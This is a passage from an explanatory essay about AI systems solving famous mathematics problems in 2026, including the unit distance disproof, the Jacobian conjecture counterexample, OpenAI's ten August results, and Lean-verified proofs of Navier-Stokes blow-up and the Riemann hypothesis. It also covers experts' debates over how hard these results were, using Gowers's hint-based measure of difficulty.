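Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (What's new, 2026) compares the constructions. Erdős kept the degree fixed and used more and more primes, while OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow.

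The model proved that some exponent above 1 works but didn't calculate one. The first explicit exponent, from Alon and colleagues, was only about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ because they wanted a short proof. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) tightened every step and reached 1.014114. By early July, the record was about 1.0358.

Even with these exponents, Sawin's bound overtakes Erdős's only when the number of points has about 10²¹ digits, by a rough calculation from the two formulas. Understanding AI drew a small pattern of the new kind with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances. A square grid of 1,296 points had 7,632. Anyone who tried such patterns on a computer would have become more confident that Erdős was right.

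### How the experts changed their minds

Timothy Gowers heard about the result on a video call and mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening considering whether it might soon "be all over for mathematicians". The next morning he learned from an email that the model had disproved it, "which came as a big relief".

Gowers felt this relief when he knew only what type of result it was and hadn't yet seen the solution, so it wasn't hindsight bias. A proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, though he added that he wasn't saying this had happened. Tao's post gives a reason to think that a proof would have been much harder. If we replace the unit circle with a parabola in the problem, the 1984 bound of *n*^(4/3) is the best possible. Any improvement on that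 bound, let alone a proof of Erdős's conjecture, would therefore have to use some property of circles that parabolas don't share.

Still, the disproof needed more than a single counterexample like the line of arithmetic that refuted Euler's conjecture about fifth powers. No one set of points can refute a claim about what happens as *n* grows, so the model had to describe an infinite family of sets and prove that they had enough unit distances, and most of the work was in that proof.

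Bloom was very surprised that an AI had settled the problem. He was somewhat less surprised when he learned that it had found a counterexample, and less again when he learned that the counterexample was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. The first drop in surprise, like Gowers's relief, was a response to the type of result. The second fits the hindsight argument much better, as Bloom wrote that the generalisation was natural "with the benefit of hindsight".

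He also explained why people had missed it. A human solver would have had to be a good mathematician who

- was spending a lot of time on the problem;
- was seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, even though Erdős had always believed it;
- thought that other number fields were promising enough to explore at length;
- knew enough class field theory, a specialised part of number theory, to see that existing theorems would finish the job.

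Suppose, for illustration, that among good mathematicians who spent a lot of time on the problem, one in ten met each of the other three conditions, independently of the rest. Then only one in a thousand would have met them all, so a problem could be famous for eighty years without such a person coming along. Bloom thought that the AI met all four conditions because it combined "superhuman levels of patience" with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. He was claiming that the AI was superhuman at two parts of mathematical work, not at mathematics as a whole.

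Bloom's explanation justifies rating the problem as easier, but not by as much as it might seem. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist at Princeton, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. People had put little effort into disproving the conjecture, but Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" and made no progress. There were too many things to decide at once, such as how large the primes and the region should be, and intuition was little help. Tsimerman agreed that nothing in the finished solution was all that surprising, but warned that it is always tempting to read a completed proof and "declare it obvious after the fact".

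Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, compared it to people's short, clever solutions to a few other well-known problems, such as Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture in computer science. Litt suggested that such problems may stay open because researchers have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or because the solution needs ideas from an area that few of them know. Both explanations fit the unit distance problem. Litt thought that such problems had been rare historically but that we would soon discover quite a few more. If so, AI's results will partly reflect how mathematicians have divided their attention.

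The experts still thought highly of the result as mathematics. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation, and Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. But they revised their view of how much the result implied about AI. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, even Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

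### Measuring difficulty in hints

Gowers's idea of measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need came out of discussions with colleagues at Cambridge. He called it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Gowers's version replaces the computer with an expert.

Gowers suggested a measure of something like 2^*k* + *t*, where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from them. The first term is 2^*k* because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible hints of that length.

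Suppose an expert would need a million hours to find some proof alone. A 10-bit hint cuts this to 200 hours, so the formula gives 1,024 + 200 = 1,224. A 30-bit hint that gives away nearly everything cuts it to one hour, but 2³⁰ is over a billion, so the result is far higher. Hints that save a lot of time for their length give the lowest values. The formula is only a sketch, and Gowers pointed out that it leaves out the time spent exploring possible hints. If the expert had to spend 200 hours on each of the 1,024 possible 10-bit hints, the search would take 204,800 hours.

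For the unit distance problem, Gowers listed three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Use a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded in size.

To measure the length of the hints, Gowers imagined a book of hints in which the most widely useful ones have the shortest codes. "Look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample" might be 0 and 1, so the first hint would be one bit long. But Gowers had thought about the problem, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. He wanted the measure to reflect that a surprising hint helps more than its code length suggests. One standard way is to count log₂(1/*p*) bits for a hint to which the expert had given probability *p*. For someone who was 95% sure that the conjecture was true, learning that it is false counts as log₂ 20, or about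 4.3 bits. The hint's contribution to the total is 2 raised to its number of bits, so it rises from 2 to 20.

The second hint is generic, and Gowers thought it would take a mathematician quite far, since the Gaussian integers are an obvious thing to generalise. Will Sawin explained why it isn't enough. The natural way to follow it is to fix another number field and take larger and larger regions, but every field gives exactly Erdős's bound again. Nothing in the calculation suggests that the choice of field matters, so there is no reason to try a sequence of fields. Sawin proposed the third hint, which gets past this obstacle, though he doubted that it would reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise.

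Gowers concluded that the total length of the hints was probably fairly short. He compared this problem with the distinct distances problem, which Erdős posed in the same 1946 paper and which asks how few different distances *n* points can determine. Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved it around 2010, with a proof that brought unexpected tools into the subject. Gowers guessed that an expert would have needed a much longer list of hints to find that proof, though he called this wild speculation. If he was right, AI might have an advantage only on problems where broad knowledge and a willingness to pursue unlikely ideas make up for an inability to find proofs that need a long list of hints.

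Listing the hints an expert would have needed is a better way to judge difficulty than asking whether the steps look obvious, because it directs attention to what the expert would have lacked before the solution appeared. But the judgement is still not fully objective. People who already knew the solution wrote the hints, and this probably makes the list shorter than it should be.

Nobody has written the book of hints. Gowers suggested that, in context, part of the third hint might shrink to a general instruction to replace the original goal with a "non-uniform version". The meaning of that instruction is clear to someone who knows the answer, but anyone else might find ten plausible meanings and have to try them all. To prevent this, somebody would have to fix the codes before the solution was known.

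The estimate can also only fall, because any list of hints that works shows that the proof is at most that hard, and further study may turn up a shorter list. This had started to happen by July, when people using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found a construction halfway between Erdős's and OpenAI's, in which the number of primes and the degree both grow. Tao could easily imagine that someone might have found this construction first, as a fairly natural change to Erdős's grid, and that someone else might then have improved it to OpenAI's version. That makes the discovery look like two moderate steps instead of one large one, although nobody had taken the first step in eighty years.

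Tsimerman's attempt suggests that *t* was large even for an excellent number theorist with most of the hints. By his own account, he had the first two hints and part of the third before any solution existed, and still gave up. He worked on the problem only briefly, though, so we can't conclude much from this.

The comparison with Guth and Katz has better evidence, because some of it dates from before their proof and so can't be a product of hindsight. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), recalls that in 2005 and again in 2009 mathematicians observed that existing techniques could never show that *n* points determine many more than *n*^(8/9) distinct distances. Guth and Katz reached *n*/log *n*, so they must have done something new. Nobody had found a similar barrier to building a counterexample for unit distances, and the techniques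 for doing so were already in the literature.

Gowers didn't expect AI to remain limited to short hints. He saw no obvious sign in the model's written reasoning that it explored possible hints much less efficiently than people do. In May he bet that progress would not plateau soon, and that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

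### Could an older model have done it?

The writer Erik Hoel raised a different objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*. Hoel called the result historic, but argued that OpenAI's announcement also implied that its new model was a step up from earlier ones. To show that, OpenAI would have needed to run earlier models on the same problem as controls. Otherwise, the success might be due to a long search across many Erdős problems, something unusually easy about this one, or better prompting.

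There was already some evidence that an older model could find the disproof. The mathematician Xiao Ma got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to do so. Hoel read the transcript and found few hints. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, then asked it for a few profound ideas and had it develop one. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model's real contribution was to make such discoveries easier. Hoel compared Ma's hints to the magic feather in *Dumbo*, which the elephant turns out not to need.

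The feather, though, was the first hint on Gowers's list, which had never occurred to him. It also removed the main reason to give up, since a model told that a disproof exists has reason to persist with an idea that looks hopeless. The original model had neither advantage. According to a commenter on Gasarch's post, OpenAI's published prompt was to prove or disprove the conjecture. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, noted that the model nevertheless spent most of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample. So Ma's experiment shows that the older model could supply the later hints itself, but not that it would have tried to disprove the conjecture without being told it was false.

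Other systems also came close. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access, passing on partial results and failed attempts. They produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. Anthropic employees reported similar results with Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. They said they gave the problem to isolated copies of the model, which often took a different route from OpenAI's.

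The Mythos construction that Tao describes is weaker than OpenAI's, which refuted both forms of the conjecture. The Mythos construction has about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log log *n*) unit distances, with one more logarithm than Erdős's formula. This refutes the strong form, that Erdős's formula can't be improved, and an entry on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, contains a computer-checked disproof of that form. But the extra term in the exponent still shrinks to zero, so the construction doesn't refute the $500 version.

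These reproductions weaken the case for a sudden jump in ability between one model and the next, though if anything they show that more systems were capable of such a result than anyone had realised. They are also poor controls, because people ran them after the answer was public, on a problem they had picked because an AI had already solved it. And one success is little evidence of how large the gap between two models is. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's chart shows that its new model solved the problem in only about half of its runs, even with the largest budget. A model that succeeded in 2% of runs would still have an even chance of at least one success in 35 tries. A useful control would give both models the same prompt and budget, without hints, and compare how often they succeed.

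To find out whether the AI was better than mathematicians, we would need a different control, with human experts. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group with their combined expertise would have found a counterexample if it had set out to find one a month earlier and had spent as long on it as the nine later spent studying the AI's solution. But she saw no particular reason why anyone would have assembled such a group or why its members would have agreed to take part. Nobody can run that experiment now, because every suitable expert knows the answer. We can still give the problem to AI models whose training ended before May 2026, as long as they have no internet access.

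Wood also pointed out that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but didn't say how many there were or what happened with the others. Google DeepMind did report how many problems it had tried in an earlier study. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an AI agent called Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems and solved four open ones on its own. None of the four was nearly as famous as the unit distance problem.

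## The ten results of August 2026 and Gowers's test for a deeper kind of success

In May, Gowers had bet that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that hindsight couldn't explain away. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results. Gowers found OpenAI's results extraordinarily impressive, but they didn't convince him that AI was better than people at every aspect of mathematics, and he described a result that would impress him more.

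### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions sends each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be reversed locally. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have an inverse that is also a polynomial map. The Jacobian conjecture is that it must, in any number of dimensions.

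Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) includes Fable's map in full. The three new coordinates are

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check the three points by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the whole example in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, within a day or so of the announcement. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) then extended the idea to every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case stayed open.

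Finding the map by trying coefficients would have been nearly hopeless. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, and the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients in total. But Tao's post also shows where such a map might come from. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be factored into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, one for each choice of the linear factor's root. If we change the cubic slightly, its roots move slightly, so we can still tell which one belonged to the linear factor. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic is therefore locally reversible if they share no root, even though three different pairs give the same product.

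A counterexample needs this behaviour, but a linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, and the map has only three variables. Two extra conditions reduce the five dimensions to three. The pairs that meet both conditions form a curved set, which surprisingly becomes ordinary three-dimensional space after a polynomial change of coordinates. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no completely satisfying geometric explanation for it.

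Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how somebody could have found the example without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from *x* + *x*²*y*, a polynomial familiar to specialists, extends it to *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, and then makes the simplest choice at each step. Several pages of school-style algebra lead to Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the variables.

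Van den Essen's account suggests that the problem was not simple. He had four decades of experience and already had the starting point and the algebra, but he lacked a reason to think that they led anywhere. He recalls assuming at first that extending *x* + *x*²*y* in this way was too much to hope for. A former student's remark about the third coordinate of the AI's map prompted the attempt.

### OpenAI's ten results

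An internal version of Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September, produced the ten results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

| Problem | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower limit on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space than anyone had proved before | General theorem |
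| Codes | Much tighter limits on how many code words can all differ by a given amount | General theorem |
| Non-sofic groups | At least one group is not sofic | Example |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | An associated algebra does not always identify a group that the conjecture covers | Counterexample |
| Arithmetic circuits | Computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, takes more operations than anyone had proved | General theorem |
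| Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning every copy of a two-player quantum game falls exponentially as copies are added | General theorem |
| Closest vector problem | Finding the lattice point nearest to a given point is hard even approximately | General theorem |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior lattice point | General theorem |
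| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | R(3, …, 3) grows faster than exponentially | Example |
| Extremal graph theory | Two conjectures about networks that avoid given patterns are false | Counterexamples |

Group theorists had wanted an example of a non-sofic group since around 2000. A group is a collection of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube, and its multiplication table records the result of each combination. The Rényi Institute (2026) calls a group sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of this table as accurately as we like. The whole numbers under addition are sofic. Although there are infinitely many of them, we can represent each one as a turn by that many places on a clock face with a million positions. Turning by 2 places and then by 3 is the same as turning by 5, and the approximation fails only for very large numbers.

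The proof that some group can't be imitated has two main steps. First, the model showed that if certain large, rigid groups were sofic, a smaller group inside them would have a stronger property: each finite part of its multiplication table would appear exactly in some finite group. Second, it built a large group of this kind around Thompson's group V, which mathematicians already knew to lack this property.

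The Cambridge group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American for *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that he was stunned until he read the proof as he would have read a person's. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. On the evening of the announcement, he posted a different non-sofic group. Apart from the model's key step, he used only things he had known two days earlier. In the later version of his paper, *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026), he wrote that experts could probably have proved the key step but might not have thought of stating it. There were countless possible stronger versions of the 2019 theorem. Many were surely false, and many others might be true but useless.

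The Ramsey result is easier to state. R(3, 3) is 6 because six is the smallest number of people that must include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. With *k* colours instead of two relationships, R(3, …, 3) is the smallest number of points for which every colouring of the connections contains a triangle of a single colour. To show that this number is large, we have to colour the connections between many points without making such a triangle. One way is to label 2^*k* points with different strings of *k* binary digits and colour each connection by the first place where the two strings differ. Each place has only two possible digits, so three strings can't all differ from one another there, and no triangle has a single colour.

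Before August, every known construction was exponential, meaning that it grew by at most a fixed factor with each extra colour. The model's construction grows by a factor that increases without limit. Steiner (2026) gives its bound as about *k*^(*k*/3) in *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential*. The construction repeatedly joins many copies of a smaller colouring, each of which leaves a different set of colours unused. Each connection between two copies takes a colour that exactly one of them leaves unused, and a rule for choosing that colour prevents single-coloured triangles. The rule relies on a lemma from research on puzzles in which people guess the colours of their own hats.

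### Cost, selection and failures

OpenAI originally said its ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Fournier-Facio pointed out that this was wrong for non-sofic groups, because of the 2016 and 2019 papers, and reported that OpenAI withdrew the claim on 3 August. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University complained to Scientific American that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from his 2016 paper, and that OpenAI had presented this argument as the model's.

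OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Its wording suggests a total for all ten, though Willison understood it as less than $2,000 each. Either amount is far less than a mathematician's annual salary. But the figure covers only the successes, and OpenAI didn't publish how many problems the model had failed to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems and added that the company hadn't spent much on each.

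A commenter on Understanding AI noted that nine of the ten Erdős problems on Bloom's April list were still open after the August release, and thought that OpenAI had probably tried every Erdős problem. If so, Astra failed on all nine within whatever budget OpenAI gave it.

Alpöge gave the ten August problems to Fable. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that within 24 hours it had solved five of them on its own, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The five were Connes's conjecture, arithmetic circuits, parallel repetition, the closest vector problem and Ehrhart's conjecture. Fable and Astra found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture. An AI had already solved these problems, as with the repeats of the unit distance disproof. But if Alpöge's account is right, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was smaller than the announcement suggested, and part of Astra's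 success came from OpenAI's decision to try these problems.

### Gowers's explanation

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published on 12 August, Gowers (2026) observed that AI had solved almost all of its most famous problems by finding counterexamples: unit distances, the Jacobian conjecture, non-sofic groups and Ramsey numbers. He didn't think AI was especially good at counterexamples, though, since looking for a proof often means looking for an object too, such as a quantity that distinguishes two shapes or a stronger statement that is easier to prove by induction. He also didn't think every example on the list was a *counter*example. Few experts had firmly believed that all groups were sofic, and he had once tried to prove the Ramsey result himself.

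He also stressed that models can prove difficult statements. Six of OpenAI's ten results are general theorems. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public OpenAI model, proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour (Alberto, 2026). The conjecture is that if removing any single connection never splits a network, some collection of loops in it uses every connection exactly twice.

Gowers attributed the pattern to wide knowledge and the capacity to make many failed attempts, much the same strengths that Bloom had seen in the unit distance disproof. Models should therefore do best where the right method is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. He found some support for this in the reactions of experts, who were often amazed at first but decided, after looking more closely, that a suitable expert could have found the solution quite easily with "the right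 small hint".

Gowers thought people were still better at sensing whether an approach is getting anywhere, an ability he called "nose". Testing standard examples or picking an object at random takes little of it. It matters more when a mathematician leaves an object undefined and works out its properties from what the proof requires, or tries to prove the opposite of a statement and learns from the failure.

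A hypothetical example shows why this might limit even a fast machine. Van den Essen's route to the Jacobian counterexample involved about nine choices. If each had five reasonable options, a computer testing a thousand combinations a second would test them all in about half an hour. With thirty choices, it would need about 30 billion years, so only a searcher who could discard most options early would have a chance.

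Gowers gave two reasons why models might not develop a nose easily. They learn from "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers", and a system that can explore thousands of dead ends gains little by avoiding them. His own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro were consistent with this view. The model would report that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress.

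The shortage of recorded dead ends may not last, because AI companies can keep their models' full reasoning. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, which a model wrote from those records, describes a "long and useful failed route" to Ehrhart's conjecture and a long detour on the closest vector problem. Gowers suggested that companies could also penalise models in training for exploring too many dead ends. He also argued that if AI were better than people at everything in mathematics, it would already have produced far more results, because it works so fast. That argument became somewhat weaker in October, when OpenAI released its hundreds of manuscripts.

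Not every expert thought a small hint would have been enough. Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of the parallel repetition theorem in 2016 and had always meant to return to the problem. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the model's proof begins where the 2016 paper stopped, but that its central calculation appears without explanation. Yuen couldn't yet see why anyone would have tried it. This was a first reaction, and specialists in operator theory might find the calculation familiar. Still, Yuen's reaction differs from the usual amazement followed by recognition.

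### The cap-set proof

Gowers would be confident that AI had overcome this limit if it produced a proof that surprised him as much as the solution of the cap-set problem did in 2016. The method should be new, hard to find by accident, and beautiful and natural in hindsight.

In the card game Set, each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such triple. The largest cap set has 20 of the 81 cards. The cap-set problem is to find how this maximum size grows with *n* when each card has *n* features and the deck has 3ⁿ cards.

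For decades the best upper bounds were only slightly better than 3^*n*/*n*. In May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach introduced a new method for a related problem, and within days Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt each used it to show that a cap set has at most about 2.756^*n* cards. With 1,000 features, the old bound allowed a cap set to contain roughly one card in a thousand, and the new bound reduces that to fewer than one in 10³⁶. Tao's version of the argument goes like this.

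1. **Turn the rule into arithmetic.** Call the three values 0, 1 and 2, and count modulo 3, so that 3 is the same as 0. Three cards *x*, *y* and *z* form a set, or are all the same card, exactly when their values for every feature add up to 0.
2. **Turn the arithmetic into a polynomial.** For each feature, take 1 − (*x* + *y* + *z*)², which is 1 if the values add up to 0 and 0 otherwise. Multiply these expressions together for all *n* features. The product is 1 when the cards pass the test and 0 when they fail.
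3. **Apply it to a cap set.** A cap set contains no sets, so the polynomial is 1 only when *x*, *y* and *z* are the same card. If we write its values in a cube-shaped table, there are 1s along the main diagonal and 0s everywhere else.
4. **Break the polynomial into simple pieces.** Every term has degree at most 2*n*, shared among the three cards, so at least one card contributes degree 2*n*/3 or less. Group the terms by this low-degree part. Each group is then a function of one card multiplied by a function of the other two.
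5. **Count the pieces.** A diagonal table with *N* ones can't be the sum of fewer than *N* such pieces, so the cap set has no more cards than there are groups. Each feature's exponent is 0, 1 or 2, so a typical product has degree about *n*, and products of degree 2*n*/3 or less are exponentially rare. There are fewer than 2.756^*n* of them for each of the three cards.

For the real game, there are 15 low-degree products, so the argument gives an upper bound of 45 cards. This bound is weak for four features, but its advantage over the old bounds grows exponentially with *n*.

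### When looking natural is a compliment

The cap-set proof fits on a page or two and needs no advanced theorem. A reader who judged it only by its steps could dismiss it the way experts have dismissed some AI proofs. But Gowers considers such ease a mark of the best human mathematics, even though, according to the hindsight argument, it makes an AI's solution look ordinary.

The conflict mostly disappears if we ask what experts would have tried before they saw the solution. After reading the non-sofic proof, Fournier-Facio concluded that experts had already been close to its key step. Gowers described the cap-set method as "utterly different from anything I had thought about trying", and it came to seem natural as people learned to use it. In his hint sequence, an idea that experts would not have thought of trying counts as a long hint.

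By this standard the August results do well in some respects. The Ramsey construction gave a far better lower bound than any before it, as the cap-set proof had done for upper bounds. Gowers also remembered a burst of activity after the cap-set proof, and the non-sofic proof led to one too. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, whose earlier work the non-sofic proof used, had a more robust construction by 7 August. By October, *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) and *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) had constructed non-sofic groups with further unusual properties. But follow-up papers are weaker evidence of a fruitful idea than they were in 2016, because AI can now write them. Steiner extended the Ramsey result to longer cycles three days after OpenAI's announcement, and credits the proof entirely to ChatGPT.

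The results fall short on surprise, at least for Gowers, who had been looking in the right direction on the Ramsey problem. But surprise is hard to test because it depends on the reader, and people who see an AI solve famous problems every month may become harder to surprise. Humans have also met this standard, so an AI that met it would match the best human work of this kind but not necessarily exceed it. An AI that used exhaustive search to solve far more problems than the whole profession might never meet it.

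Gowers also worried that an idea that looked original might come from an obscure paper in the model's training data. He suggested testing weaker models that developers had partly shielded from the mathematical literature on a carefully designed set of problems. The cap-set problem would be a good one to include if the model were trained only on text from before May 2016.

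## Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis: when the most famous problems fall

Neglect may explain some of AI's earlier successes. Few people had seriously tried to disprove the unit distance conjecture, for example. By contrast, many mathematicians had worked seriously on the two problems that AI solved in the autumn of 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years and the Riemann hypothesis for 167. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each as one of its Millennium Prize Problems.

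### How a fluid can blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes over time. The prize question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. If not, its velocity can become infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up or singularity. No real fluid reaches infinite velocity, so a blow-up would mean that the equations sometimes stop describing real fluids.

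A much simpler equation shows how a quantity can become infinite at a definite moment. If a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own square, its value at time *t* is 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 at *t* = 0.5, 100 at *t* = 0.99 and infinite at *t* = 1. A fluid can also amplify its own motion, but friction counters this by smoothing out small, fast whirls. It is hard to determine whether the amplification can ever overcome the friction.

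The Clay Institute's version of the problem lets an outside force act on the fluid. Howlett writes in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that most experts left this force out because they assumed it made no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who work with pencil and paper, saw a way to use it. The force must stay smooth even at the moment of the blow-up. Without that requirement the problem would be trivial, since we could choose a motion that blows up and calculate the force that produces it. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work on similar equations, the force was too rough.

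Tao (2026) described their strategy in a post on 8 September. It starts with a large, slow motion and adds a small, very fine ripple. The large motion amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the large motion. Once the ripple dominates, it amplifies a still finer one in the same way, and so on. If each stage took half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages would take only twice as long as the first.

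Tristan Buckmaster of New York's Courant Institute and Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, worked on this approach for about a year with the help of Anthropic's models. On 15 August they used it to prove a blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations.

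In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to produce the 166-page proof, which comes with 616,000 lines of Lean. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did about a century of continuous work in total.

Late on 7 September, Buckmaster had published a statement alleging that OpenAI sent its prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. OpenAI denied the allegations. The dispute is about credit, but it also affects what the proof shows about the model. Telling a model that the approach works for the Euler equations would be a valuable hint, much like telling it that the unit distance conjecture is false. A model without that hint would have to pick the approach from many others.

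Most of the hints were already public: look for a blow-up, use the outside force, and build the flow from finer and finer ripples. These hints are short, so *k* is small in Gowers's formula, 2^*k* + *t*, but *t*, the time an expert needs to finish the proof from them, may be enormous. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had the hints for years. The result therefore shows that AI was far faster than the leading specialists at completing a known programme, but it is weaker evidence that AI can come up with the programme.

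In November, again with heavy use of AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved a blow-up without the outside force, which some readers might have called a loophole. They followed a plan that experts had expected to work but nobody had managed to carry out. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact one exists nearby.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

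In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains his hypothesis that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson restates the Riemann hypothesis in terms of primes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, independently of the others, we could calculate the expected number of primes up to *n*. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the true number differs from this expected number by no more than roughly √*n*. Up to a trillion, for example, the expected number is about 37.6 billion, and the true number differs by about 38,000, well below √*n*, which is a million. Checks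 like this can't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many primes.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a proof that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. Alpöge and Claude's proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which gives similar control over primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper.

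The Lean community spent the next day checking the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof and gave four reasons:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
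- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, which addresses the worry about bugs in Lean itself. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker finished in less than half an hour.

Alpöge wrote in his note that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. Three days later he admitted that this number was a joke and that he had made the proof long on purpose. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than sixteen years to read at ten pages a day.

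On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version also passed all the checks. The length of the first version was therefore very weak evidence of how hard the theorem was.

### A certain proof that nobody has read

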